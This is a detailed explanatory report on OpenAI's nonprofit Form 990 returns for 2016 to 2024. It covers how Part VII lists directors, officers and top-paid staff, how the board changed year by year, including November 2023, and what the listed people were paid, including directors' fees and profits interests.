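# OpenAI's directors, officers and top-paid staff in its Form 990 tax filings, 2015 to 2024

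## What the filings are and whom they must name

OpenAI Inc. is the nonprofit that the maker of ChatGPT grew from. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, set it up as a Delaware corporation in December 2015. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it is exempt from income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, a group of companies under its control that could take investors' money and that came to employ nearly all of OpenAI's staff. The nonprofit changed its name to the OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025 and recorded the change three weeks later in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. It is still the same legal entity, with the same employer identification number, 81-0861541.

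Form 990 is the public information return that most US tax-exempt organisations file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An organisation must file the full form if it has gross receipts of at least $200,000 for the year or assets of at least $500,000 at year-end, and OpenAI's nonprofit has met at least one of those thresholds every year since 2016. Part VII of the form lists directors, officers and some employees, with their hours and pay, and separates what the nonprofit paid them from what its companies paid them. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives the rules for filling it in.

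### One row of the table

The row for Chris Clark, the nonprofit's treasurer and secretary, in OpenAI's 2024 return uses every column.

Column A gives the person's name and title, which for Clark is "Treas/Sec". Column B estimates average weekly hours, with those for the nonprofit above a dotted line and those for related organisations, which in OpenAI's case means the for-profit companies, below it. Clark's entries are 10 and 30. The IRS does not accept "as needed" or "40+" in place of a specific number. Column C has tick-boxes for the person's position. Each person gets one tick unless they are both an officer and a director, as Altman is.

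The last three columns show pay. Column D, $12,933 for Clark, is reportable compensation from the nonprofit. Reportable compensation is pay on a W-2, the annual wage statement for employees, or on a 1099, the equivalent for contractors. Directors' fees go on a 1099 because tax law treats a company's directors as contractors. Column E, $166,484, is reportable compensation from related organisations. Column F, $36,604, is other compensation, an estimate of benefits and deferred pay from the nonprofit and related organisations combined. Schedule J, an attachment that breaks down the pay of some listed people, lists Clark's entire $36,604 as nontaxable benefits from a related organisation.

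Clark's three amounts add up to $216,021. Filers rank people by this total, so in 2024 Clark is second of twelve and Altman, the chief executive, is tenth.

According to column B, Clark spent a quarter of the working week on the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's share of the reportable compensation, given in column D, was only about 7% ($12,933 out of $179,417). OpenAI explained in Schedule O, the attachment for written explanations, that a related organisation set the pay under its own standard practices and that the nonprofit took on "a modest portion" of it, using a "conservative estimate" of the time involved. The column D figure therefore reflects an accounting decision about how to divide one salary, and is a poor guide to what the treasurer's job was worth.

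Someone with a zero in column E may still have been paid by a related organisation, because the IRS lets a filer leave out pay from any single related organisation that comes to less than $10,000 for the year. In the IRS's example, an officer gets $6,000, $15,000 and $50,000 from three related organisations, and the filer needs to report only $65,000 in the column. The nonprofit reported twelve related companies for 2024, so small payments from them could in principle be missing. Column F has a similar exception for single benefits under $10,000, but the filer must include retirement, other deferred pay and health benefits whatever their size.

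### The classes of listed people

The IRS sets a different test for each class. Any pay threshold generally applies to combined pay from the filer and related organisations.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Reportable compensation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Current directors | Anyone with a vote on the board at any time in the year | None |
| Current officers | People the organisation elected or appointed to run its daily operations, plus its top manager and top financial official whatever their titles | None |
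| Key employees | Other employees with enough responsibility, up to 20 of them | Over $150,000 |
| Highest compensated employees | The five best-paid employees outside the classes above | Over $100,000 |
| Former officers and key employees | People who held such a post in one of the five previous years | Over $100,000 |
| Former directors | People who sat on the board in one of the five previous years | Over $10,000, for their past service as directors |
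| Former highest compensated employees | People in the top five in one of the five previous years who have since left the filer's employment and whose pay would still rank there | Over $100,000 |

Each filing must list everyone who served as a director or officer for even one day of the year it covers, whether or not they were paid. Unpaid board members therefore appear with zeros for pay.

A key employee must be paid more than $150,000 and also pass a responsibility test. To pass, the employee must have influence over the whole organisation similar to that of a director or officer; manage a segment that makes up at least 10% of the organisation's activities, assets, income or expenses; or control, alone or with others, at least 10% of its capital spending, operating budget or payroll. If more than 20 employees pass both tests, the filer lists the 20 best paid.

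In the IRS's hospital example, the head of a cardiology department that brings in more than 10% of the hospital's income is a key employee, but a radiologist who supervises nobody outside their own cases is not, whatever their salary. A star researcher at an AI laboratory with no team or budget is much like the radiologist, and would be listed only as one of the five highest compensated employees.

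The rules on former office-holders explain two of the names in the 2024 table. OpenAI listed Greg Brockman as a former director and president, with no hours for the nonprofit, 40 hours a week for related organisations and $240,176 in column E. It had to list him because he was a former officer paid more than $100,000. The reason for listing Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, is less clear. His title in the table is "Director (Former)" and his column E figure is $108,149, but the $10,000 test for former directors counts only pay for having been a director. OpenAI probably listed him under the $100,000 rule for former officers and key employees, since some earlier returns gave his title as research director. This is an inference, as the 2024 return doesn't explain why he was listed.

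### Why senior staff of the for-profit arm can be absent

All these tests start from a person's position at the organisation that files the return. Pay from a related organisation can bring someone's total above a threshold, but a job there does not make that person an employee of the filer.

Suppose OpenAI LLC, one of the for-profit companies, had hired a head of engineering in 2022 at $1 million a year, and that this person had never held a post at the nonprofit. The nonprofit's return would be complete without naming the person, who would not be one of its officers, employees or voting board members. The salary would not matter, because the tests for key employees and the five highest compensated employees cover only the nonprofit's own employees. The rules on former office-holders would not apply either, because the person had no earlier post there.

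Tax law treats some wholly owned companies, which the IRS calls disregarded entities, as part of their owner, so their staff can count as key employees or highest compensated employees of the filer. OpenAI reported one for 2024, OpenAI GP LLC, through which the nonprofit controlled the other companies. It reported those others, including OpenAI LLC and OpenAI Global LLC, as corporations or partnerships. That makes them related organisations, so their employees do not count towards either group.

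In 2024 the nonprofit reported only one employee. Its expense statement shows $12,933 in pay to current officers and nothing in other salaries, so that employee must have been Clark, who was already listed as an officer. This left no one to list in the two classes meant for employees. All twelve people in the table were there because of a current or former role at the nonprofit itself. An executive of the for-profit arm who had never held such a role had no reason to appear.

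### The available years and the gap at 2015

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, in its Nonprofit Explorer database, is the most convenient collection of the filings. As of January 2026 it had nine returns, one for each year from 2016 to 2024, all with Part VII pay. The summary tables give names, titles and the three pay columns, but the hours and tick-boxes are only in the full returns. ProPublica warns that amended returns may be missing.

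The page has nothing for 2015, although the nonprofit dates from that December. If it used the calendar year, its first tax year lasted only a few weeks and ended on 31 December 2015. The nonprofit may still have filed for those weeks, because ProPublica's database leaves out Form 990-N, a brief electronic notice also known as an e-Postcard. Organisations whose gross receipts are normally $50,000 or less can send the IRS this notice instead of a fuller return.

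The 2016 figures fit that explanation. The nonprofit took in $2,569,398 more than it spent that year and ended it with net assets of the same amount. Unless there was some adjustment, it started the year with net assets of zero, so a notice may well have been enough for 2015. This evidence isn't conclusive, because money that arrived and left within December 2015 would produce the same zero. It is still unclear whether the nonprofit sent a notice, a short-year return or neither. The answer matters for finding the earliest job titles, because only a full return would have included the Part VII table.

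The application for tax exemption, Form 1023, might fill the gap, because it lists the applicant's directors and officers and their actual or proposed pay. A charity of this kind normally files one to get IRS recognition, so the nonprofit should have a copy. To be exempt from the day it was formed, an organisation generally has to apply within 27 months of the end of the month in which it was formed, which here means by the end of March 2018. ProPublica's page includes only returns, but the IRS requires exempt organisations to let the public inspect their applications.

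### Filing dates and public access

A calendar-year filer owes its return by 15 May of the following year, but can file one more form to get an automatic extension to mid-November. Tax990's *Understanding Form 990-PF*, a software vendor's guide to the equivalent form for private foundations, gives 16 November 2026 as the extended deadline for 2025 returns, because the 15th is a Sunday.

The nonprofit has recently used almost all of that time. It signed its 2023 return on 13 November 2024, two days before the extended deadline. Altman signed the 2024 return on Monday, 17 November 2025, the last possible day because the 15th was a Saturday. The public therefore waited about 22 months to learn what someone earned in January 2024. Review takes up part of the time. According to OpenAI, the board's audit committee approves the return, and every director then receives a copy before it goes to the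 IRS.

After filing, the nonprofit must let people inspect the return and must either supply copies on request or post it online. This duty lasts three years from the due date or the filing date, whichever is later. It should have lapsed by now for the 2016 to 2020 returns, so access to the early returns depends on IRS releases and on archives such as ProPublica's, which draws on those releases.

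Public copies of the returns do not have to name donors. Filers report large contributors to the IRS on Schedule B, but section 6104 of the tax code, which makes the returns public, exempts the names and addresses of a public charity's contributors, so gifts to the nonprofit are hard to trace from the returns alone. For 2024, OpenAI reported only $4,433 in contributions and did not have to complete Schedule B.

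The *New York Times* has obtained the 2025 return. In a report of 1 December 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the newspaper wrote that the nonprofit valued its stake in the for-profit company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The nonprofit had started that year with about $14 million on hand. The quoted passages also mention about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, but no names or pay from Part VII. Anyone who wants those can ask the nonprofit for the return, which it must now make available.

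## Directors and officers listed each year

Twenty people appear as directors in at least one of OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. Only Sam Altman does in all nine. The table below takes its titles from ProPublica's copies of the returns and spells out the abbreviations. It gives a person's full name only in the first year they appear. Because OpenAI had to list anyone who served for even a day, a row can include people who never sat on the board together.

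| Year | People with "director" in their title | Officers and other senior titles |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Chris Clark | Clark (chief operating officer), Jonathan Levy (secretary, treasurer), Greg Brockman (chief technology officer), Ilya Sutskever (research director) |
| 2017 | Musk, Altman, Clark, Brockman, Holden Karnofsky | Clark (chief operating officer, treasurer), Levy (secretary), Brockman (chief technology officer), Sutskever (research director), David Lansky (general counsel) |
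| 2018 | Musk (resigned), Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Sue Yoon | Altman (president), Clark (chief operating officer, secretary), Brockman (chief technology officer), Sutskever (research director), Lansky (general counsel) |
| 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Yoon, Reid Hoffman | As in 2018, with Clark also treasurer |
| 2020 | Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Shivon Zilis | As in 2019 |
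| 2021 | Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Zilis, Will Hurd, Helen Toner | Altman (president, CEO), Clark (secretary, treasurer), Brockman (chief technology officer), Sutskever (research director), Lansky (general counsel) |
| 2022 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd, Toner | Altman (president, CEO), Clark (secretary, treasurer) |
| 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd, Toner, Bret Taylor (chair), Lawrence Summers | Altman (president, CEO), Emmett Shear (CEO), Clark (secretary, treasurer) |
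| 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor, Summers, Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter | Altman (president, CEO), Clark (treasurer, secretary); Brockman and Sutskever as former office-holders |

The table includes Lansky, the general counsel, and Sutskever, a research director, because OpenAI grouped them with its leadership. Their titles alone don't make them officers. In 2018 the nonprofit's expense line for directors, officers and key employees equals, to the dollar, the pay and benefits of Brockman, Clark, Lansky and Sutskever. That return also lists Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, as a "Research Director", but the total excludes his pay, so he belongs with the five highest compensated employees instead.

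### The first roster

Siviq, a website that republishes data from nonprofits' returns, has the weekly hours for 2016:

| Person | Hours for the nonprofit | Hours for related organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 3 | 0 |
| Altman | 5 | 5 |
| Clark | 20 | 20 |
| Levy | 2 | 2 |
| Brockman | 40 | 0 |
| Sutskever | 40 | 0 |

John Schulman, a co-founder with the title of senior researcher, is listed with zero hours in both columns. This is almost certainly wrong, because he was one of the five highest compensated employees and the other four are each listed with 40 hours. The raw data has one entry for each of the eleven people in the return, so the zero is unlikely to be another person's figure in the wrong row. Whoever prepared the return probably left his hours blank.

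The titles in the returns also differ from those OpenAI used in public. Its founding announcement in December 2015 called Musk and Altman co-chairs, but the 2016 return lists both only as directors. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's attorney general, gives a third set of titles, with Clark as president and director, Levy as secretary and treasurer, and Musk and Altman as directors.

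The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, require the nonprofit to have a president, a secretary and a treasurer. The president is the chief executive and presides at board meetings, which is often a chair's job. The board could create other offices, but the bylaws include no post of chair or co-chair. On paper, then, Clark ran the nonprofit, although its tax return listed him as chief operating officer. The 2016 return is consistent with this in that it lists him as the principal officer.

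The California form is weaker evidence for 2017 than its date suggests, because its list may describe the nonprofit as it stood in 2016. The attorney general's office received the form on 28 August 2017, but the signature is undated. The list omits Brockman, although the 2016 return lists him as chief technology officer and the 2017 return lists him as both a director and chief technology officer. The records also conflict on who was secretary in 2016. Clark signed the bylaws as secretary in January, but the 2016 return lists Levy, who had signed the certificate of incorporation a month before the bylaws were signed.

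The size of the first board is less clear. Three people have "director" in their 2016 titles, but the preparer ticked the director box four times, and the return lists five voting members at the end of the year. Siviq lists the ticks without names, so the fourth could be for Brockman, Levy or Sutskever.

Adding Brockman, a natural guess given his title the following year, would not explain why the filing counts four of the five voting members as independent. Under IRS rules, a director is not independent if the organisation or a related one pays them as an officer or employee. Only Musk, Altman and Levy were unpaid in the 2016 list, so it cannot contain four independent directors. Either OpenAI miscounted, or it left out at least one director. The California form lists only three directors, which makes a miscount more likely.

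The same return is also inconsistent about Altman's role. Schedule L, which covers dealings with insiders, describes him as "Board Member/Officer" in connection with a loan he made to the nonprofit, but Part VII lists no office for him.

### Musk's exit and the changes up to 2022

OpenAI entered Musk's name in the 2018 return as "Elon Musk Resigned 22118". The digits mean 21 February 2018 in the American date order, which fits OpenAI's announcement on 20 February that he was leaving the board. In the European order, they could mean 22 January. The 2018 return lists Musk because he served for the first seven weeks of the year. Later returns did not need to list him because he was an unpaid former director.

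The lists show only the year of most other changes before 2023. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first appears in 2017. D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora), McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Yoon first appear in 2018. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, first appears in 2019, and Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, in 2020. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, and Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, first appear in 2021.

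The last list in which a person appears shows roughly when they left. Yoon last appears in the 2019 list and Karnofsky in the 2021 list. Karnofsky must have left during 2021 or right at the end of it, since he is not in the 2022 list.

Levy is last listed as an officer in 2017. Clark loses the title of director in 2018 and gradually takes over Levy's former posts. He is no longer listed as chief operating officer in 2021, but he signed the 2020 return as "COO/Sec" on 15 November 2021. He may have given up the post in the last weeks of 2021, or OpenAI may have listed the title he held when it prepared the 2021 return.

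The 2016 bylaws allowed between one and seven directors. OpenAI's board had eight voting members at the end of 2020, so OpenAI must have changed that limit if the board was properly constituted. Its 2020 return reported no significant change to its governing documents since the previous filing, which suggests it changed the limit earlier.

Under the bylaws, every director was automatically a member of the nonprofit, and there were no other members. The members could elect and remove directors, and only they could amend the bylaws. A majority of the board could therefore choose the other directors without any outside vote. Yet in its 2016 and 2020 returns, OpenAI answered "no" to the question of whether it had members, possibly because under its certificate of incorporation it was to have none. It answered "yes" in 2023 and 2024.

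The returns for 2018 to 2020 list Altman as "Dir/President", and the 2021 return is the first to list him as CEO. If the bylaws still defined the president as the chief executive, only his title changed in 2021. OpenAI had publicly called him CEO since 2019, so the returns don't reliably show when he took charge. The principal officer entry changed even later, from Clark in the 2020 return to Altman by the 2023 return.

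### Sutskever's seat on the 2020 board

On its 2020 return, OpenAI reported eight voting members at the end of the year, but only seven people have titles that use "director" or "Dir" to mean a board seat: Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley and Zilis. The eighth appears to be Sutskever, whose title, "Research Dir.", is short for research director, a job that someone could hold without a board vote.

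The tick-boxes in column C show that the missing eighth member is Sutskever. OpenAI ticked two boxes for him, which means he was both an officer and a director. Only Altman and Brockman also have two. Clark and Lansky have one each, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them.

OpenAI also reported four independent members, which matches the four directors who were unpaid that year (D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky and McCauley). The other four members were the three executives with two ticks and Zilis, whom the nonprofit paid. Both totals fit only if Sutskever was on the board.

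His title did not change to "Director" until the 2022 return, but he had been a director since 2020 at the latest. The two ticks also support the inference that he is in the 2024 list as a former officer.

In the same return, OpenAI reported the same hours for Altman, Brockman, Clark, Lansky and Sutskever, 10 a week for the nonprofit and 30 for related organisations. By 2023 the split for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever was 5 and 35, while Clark's was unchanged. The totals are always 40, so these figures look like shares of a standard working week rather than records of time spent. Most outside directors had 3 hours in 2020 and 2023, although Zilis had 10 in 2020. All outside directors had 5 in 2024.

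### The service dates for 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him as chief executive within two weeks. Part VII has no column for dates of service, so OpenAI gave them in Schedule O of its 2023 return. The last column below is a running total calculated from those dates.

| Date in Schedule O | Change | Directors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | None | 9 |
| 6 February | Hoffman leaves | 8 |
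| 25 February | Zilis leaves | 7 |
| 31 May | Hurd leaves | 6 |
| 19 November | Altman and Brockman leave the board; Shear replaces Altman as CEO | 4 |
| 29 November | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner leave; Taylor and Summers join; Altman replaces Shear as CEO | 3 |

The starting figure matches the 2022 return, which reports nine voting members at the end of the year, six of them independent. Three outside directors left in the first five months of 2023, before the crisis began. That left three executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner), so Sutskever's vote was enough to give the outsiders a majority.

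The entry for 19 November conflicts with what OpenAI said at the time. The board announced Altman's removal on 17 November and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim CEO. Its announcement also left Brockman out of the list of remaining directors. Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, took over from Murati two days later. In Schedule O, Altman and Brockman stay on until the 19th and Shear directly follows Altman, leaving no period when Murati was in charge.

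The return contains no explanation. Whoever drew up the list may have used the date of Shear's appointment as the end of Altman's term. The announcement is better evidence of the removal date, because the board issued it that day, while OpenAI signed the return a year later.

Murati is missing from Part VII as well as Schedule O, and is in none of the nine lists. An interim chief executive of the nonprofit should be listed even after two days in the post. It is hard to accept that she was interim head only of the for-profit companies, because the return lists Shear, who had the same temporary job, as CEO, with 40 hours a week for the nonprofit and none for related organisations. The omission looks like an error, unless the board never formally gave Murati the nonprofit's post.

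Shear's hours are odd because Altman, who did the same job in the same year, has 5 hours for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations. There is no sign in the return that the role moved from the companies to the nonprofit for ten days and then back.

The changes dated 29 November, by contrast, match OpenAI's announcement that day, which confirmed Altman's return and the new board. Schedule O lists him as returning as CEO but not as a director. The board ended the year with three voting members: D'Angelo; Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. OpenAI counted all three as independent. Taylor's title, "Director/Chair", is the only mention of a chair in any of the nine lists, although Brockman was publicly the board's chair until 17 November.

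### The board in 2024

OpenAI ended 2024 with nine voting board members, eight of them independent. This time they match the nine directors in the table, of whom only Altman was not independent. The others received fees, but under IRS rules directors can receive reasonable pay for serving on a board and still be independent.

Altman must have regained his seat during 2024, since he was not a director at the end of 2023. Five others were new: Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart; Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI gave no dates of service in Schedule O for 2024, so the return does not show the order in which they joined.

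Brockman's entry for that year, "Dir/Pres (Former)", conflicts with the earlier returns, none of which lists him as president. He was chief technology officer until 2021 and then only a director, while Altman had been the nonprofit's president since 2018. Brockman did use the title of president at the for-profit arm, and the preparer may have copied it from there. The entry is good evidence that he had been a director, but it does not establish that he was ever president of the nonprofit.

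## What the listed people were paid, and by whom

The largest sum in any of the nine returns is the $1.9 million the nonprofit paid Ilya Sutskever in 2016. By 2024 the nonprofit was paying only Chris Clark, who received $12,933 from it, and the for-profit companies paid the rest. The table shows the three best-paid people in each year's list, ranked by the sum of the three columns. The figures come from ProPublica.

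| Year | Person | From the nonprofit (D) | From related organisations (E) | Other compensation (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $0 | $12,282 |
| | Ian Goodfellow | $808,243 | $0 | $11,619 |
| | Pieter Abbeel | $425,000 | $0 | $4,360 |
| 2017 | Ilya Sutskever | $748,908 | $0 | $14,521 |
| | John Schulman | $718,728 | $0 | $6,577 |
| | Pieter Abbeel | $658,077 | $0 | $4,605 |
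| 2018 | John Schulman | $541,667 | $0 | $7,340 |
| | Jakub Pachocki | $416,667 | $0 | $14,842 |
| | Szymon Sidor | $413,334 | $0 | $7,684 |
| 2019 | David Luan | $242,500 | $250,265 | $11,283 |
| | John Schulman | $216,667 | $250,265 | $11,640 |
| | Christopher Olah | $286,073 | $133,485 | $11,284 |
| 2020 | Chris Clark | $50,000 | $302,538 | $8,819 |
| | Ilya Sutskever | $0 | $298,372 | $40,467 |
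| | Jerry Tworek | $141,894 | $151,060 | $18,168 |
| 2021 | Chris Clark | $50,000 | $310,600 | $12,092 |
| | Ilya Sutskever | $0 | $278,609 | $16,338 |
| | David Lansky | $0 | $261,662 | $12,233 |
| 2022 | Chris Clark | $50,000 | $325,000 | $27,441 |
| | Ilya Sutskever | $0 | $312,849 | $21,723 |
| | Rosemary Campbell | $120,000 | $60,000 | $22,269 |
| 2023 | Chris Clark | $50,000 | $325,000 | $22,354 |
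| | Ilya Sutskever | $0 | $300,000 | $22,201 |
| | Greg Brockman | $0 | $65,000 | $20,184 |
| 2024 | Greg Brockman | $0 | $240,176 | $24,013 |
| | Chris Clark | $12,933 | $166,484 | $36,604 |
| | Lawrence Summers | $0 | $143,702 | $0 |

Up to 2018 these were probably the best-paid people at OpenAI. After that they were only the best-paid people whom OpenAI had to list.

### The 2016 bonuses

Schedule J for 2016 splits pay into base salary and bonus, and only three people received a bonus. Siviq lists the amounts without names, but each one fits only one person's total.

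| Person | Base salary | Bonus | Reportable compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Goodfellow | $208,243 | $600,000 | $808,243 |
| Abbeel | $175,000 | $250,000 | $425,000 |

The bonuses total $1.85 million, just over a quarter of what the nonprofit spent that year on pay, benefits and payroll taxes for 52 employees.

The *New York Times* reported the totals in April 2018. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, the *Independent*'s reprint of that report, called the return "little-noticed" and explained that the totals included signing bonuses. OpenAI had recruited Sutskever and Goodfellow from Google, and Abbeel was on leave from a professorship at Berkeley. Goodfellow started in March 2016 and Abbeel in June, so their base salaries cover only part of the year. If Goodfellow worked ten months and Abbeel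 seven, their base salaries were equivalent to about $250,000 and $300,000 a year. That is close to what the nonprofit paid Schulman ($275,000) and Vicki Cheung, an engineer ($297,917), so without the bonuses only Sutskever's pay would have stood out.

Metz used the figures to show how much laboratories would pay for scarce talent, but warned that they might understate market pay because a nonprofit could not offer stock options. Sutskever said he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted. People in the industry told the newspaper that AI specialists with little or no experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, earned less than the bottom of that range, which supports Metz's warning.

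In Schedule J of its filing for 2016, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether anyone on the list took part in an equity-based pay arrangement, so the pay columns leave little out, at least for that year.

### Researchers' pay in 2017 and 2018

Six researchers earned more than $400,000 from the nonprofit in 2017, up from three in 2016. Schulman's pay rose from $275,000 to $718,728. Diederik Kingma ($545,833), Wojciech Zaremba ($508,584) and Andrej Karpathy ($424,231) earned less than Sutskever, Schulman and Abbeel. Some of these sums may cover less than a full year, since Metz reported that Abbeel had left to start a robotics company and Karpathy to lead AI at Tesla.

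Schulman was the highest-paid person listed in 2018, at $541,667. Pachocki, Sidor, Kingma and Dario Amodei each earned between $384,000 and $417,000. Sutskever's pay had fallen to $175,000, the same as Brockman's and 91% less than he received in 2016. The end of a one-off signing bonus accounts for $1 million of the drop, but his base salary must also have fallen, from $900,000 to at most $175,000. The returns don't include a reason for the cut. In April 2018 the *Times* quoted him as expecting salaries at OpenAI to increase.

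### The move to the for-profit payroll

The nonprofit paid all the reportable compensation in the 2018 table. Its share fell to 37% in 2019, rose to 45% in 2020, and then dropped every year to below 1% in 2024. These percentages come from adding columns D and E for everyone listed.

Column E also had entries before 2019. Clark received $164,871 from a related organisation in 2016 and $150,000 in 2017, and Lansky received $52,019 in 2017. The for-profit arm did not yet exist, so some other organisation must have paid them.

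Brockman's and Sutskever's pay probably moved from the nonprofit to the for-profit arm around the start of March 2019. The nonprofit paid each of them $29,167 that year, which equals two months of their 2018 salary.

Other staff moved more slowly. In its 2020 return, OpenAI listed Tworek and Jacob Hilton, both technical staff, as working 20 hours a week for the nonprofit and 20 for related organisations. Each received roughly half their pay from the nonprofit and the rest from the related organisations. Three others on the list still worked full-time for the nonprofit.

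The table lists fewer highest compensated employees as the nonprofit's own staff shrank. It has five for every year up to 2020, two for 2021, one for 2022 and none for 2023 or 2024. The nonprofit had 11 employees in total in 2020 and two in 2023.

The table stopped showing OpenAI's top earners because its researchers had moved to companies whose employees the nonprofit did not have to list. In 2018, the five highest compensated employees each earned at least $384,000. In 2022, Clark, the secretary and treasurer, ranked first with a total of $402,441, and the third-highest total was $202,269. This drop is not evidence that OpenAI had started paying researchers less.

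Some changes are hard to explain even for people who stayed on the list. Clark's reportable compensation fell from $375,000 in 2023 to $179,417 in 2024, although his listed hours did not change. Brockman's rose from $65,000 to $240,176. Sutskever's fell to $108,149 in 2024, 36% of his 2023 pay, which is easier to explain because he left the company in May.

### Altman's pay

Altman received nothing in 2016, 2017 or 2018. Since then, all his reportable compensation has come from related organisations.

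| Year | Reportable compensation (E) | Other compensation (F) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $24,143 | $3,957 | $28,100 |
| 2020 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's CEO received $76,001 in 2023, compared with $73,546 in 2022 (Carson and Metz, 2024, *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows*). Both figures are the sum of columns E and F, so they include benefits as well as salary.

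On the same basis, Altman's pay rose by 50% in 2024. His reportable compensation went up by only $681, or about 1%, and the rest of the increase was in column F, which more than quadrupled. Column F includes health benefits, and Altman has said he gets paid "whatever the minimum for health insurance is", but the 2024 return doesn't show which benefits grew. OpenAI did not have to break down his pay in Schedule J because the total was below $150,000.

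OpenAI's account of who approved Altman's pay has also changed. In its 2021 return, OpenAI wrote that a committee of disinterested board members set the pay of its top management using data on what similar organisations pay. In its 2023 return, it answered "no" to the question of whether independent people had reviewed and approved the chief executive's pay using such data and kept a record of the decision. It answered "yes" for 2024, and added that its compensation committee had approved Altman's pay "in a prior year". The 2023 and 2024 answers are compatible if the committee approved the pay before 2023 and did not review it that year.

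Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman in November 2023, received $3,720 from the nonprofit. Carson and Metz calculated this as $338.18 a day over the 11 days OpenAI gave as his term. Altman's reportable compensation for 2023 comes to about $178 a day.

### Directors' fees

No outside director received pay before 2020. That year the nonprofit paid Shivon Zilis $200,000, more than it paid anyone else. OpenAI reported that she worked 10 hours a week, which works out at about $385 an hour. Related organisations then paid her $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022, and paid Will Hurd $67,433 and $75,000 in the same two years. The other outside directors received nothing until 2024.

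OpenAI did not state in its returns what the $200,000 was for. It did not count Zilis as independent in 2020, but by 2022 it counted all six outside directors as independent, including her. Since ordinary board fees do not affect a director's independence, the 2020 payment may have been for other work and the later ones for serving on the board. The equal payments to Zilis and Hurd in 2022 look like a flat fee.

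The 2023 return lists zero pay for both, who left the board that year. Hurd stayed until 31 May and would have earned about $31,000 by then at his 2022 rate. That is too much to fall under the IRS's $10,000 exception, so either the fees had stopped or the return is wrong.

In 2024 all eight outside directors received fees, according to OpenAI's return for that year.

| Director | Fees in 2024 |
|---|---|
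| Lawrence Summers | $143,702 |
| Adam D'Angelo | $140,000 |
| Susan Desmond-Hellmann | $140,000 |
| Bret Taylor | $140,000 |
| Nicole Seligman | $127,500 |
| Fidji Simo | $127,500 |
| Paul Nakasone | $99,030 |
| Zico Kolter | $53,494 |
| Total (calculated) | $971,226 |

Seven of the eight received more than Altman's reportable compensation. Nakasone and Kolter probably received smaller sums because they served for less time, but the return doesn't list when they joined.

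Related organisations paid all of these fees, although OpenAI reported that the directors worked five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for related organisations. If the nonprofit had paid the fees itself, its expenses of $7.8 million would have been about an eighth higher. The arrangement also meant that the for-profit companies were paying the people whose job was to oversee them.

### Profits interests

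The pay columns can leave out most of what someone gains from working at OpenAI. In Schedule J for both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reported that three people in the table took part in an equity-based arrangement consisting of profits interests issued by a related organisation.

A profits interest is a share in a partnership's future gains. Suppose a partnership is worth $10 billion and gives an employee 0.1% of any growth beyond that. If the owners sold it the same day, the employee would get nothing, so the interest has a liquidation value of $0. If the partnership later reaches $100 billion, the employee's share of the growth is worth $90 million, before any cap on profits. None of this has to appear on the W-2 and 1099 forms used for columns D and E. OpenAI's profits interests generally vest over time, so people must keep working there to earn them.

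Filers with such arrangements are supposed to list the people involved and the amounts on Schedule J. OpenAI gave only the number of people and a note that profits interests have a liquidation value of $0 when granted. The returns therefore don't show what anyone's stake was worth in either year.

The three were probably Clark, Brockman and Sutskever. Apart from Altman, only they have working hours at related organisations in either year's table, and Carson and Metz reported that Altman had repeatedly denied owning equity in OpenAI. However, a related organisation could also have given an interest to someone else on the list.

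When OpenAI announced the partnership in 2019, it wrote that only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and that those members could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. In a 2020 filing in California, OpenAI stated that its officers and a minority of its directors had interests in the partnership.

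The board had six members from June to mid-November 2023. If the three holders were Brockman, Sutskever and Clark, only two of the six directors held stakes, which satisfies the rule. With Altman in place of Clark, half the board would have held stakes. This reasoning holds only if the rule was still in force in 2023.

### Officer pay missing from the 2023 expenses

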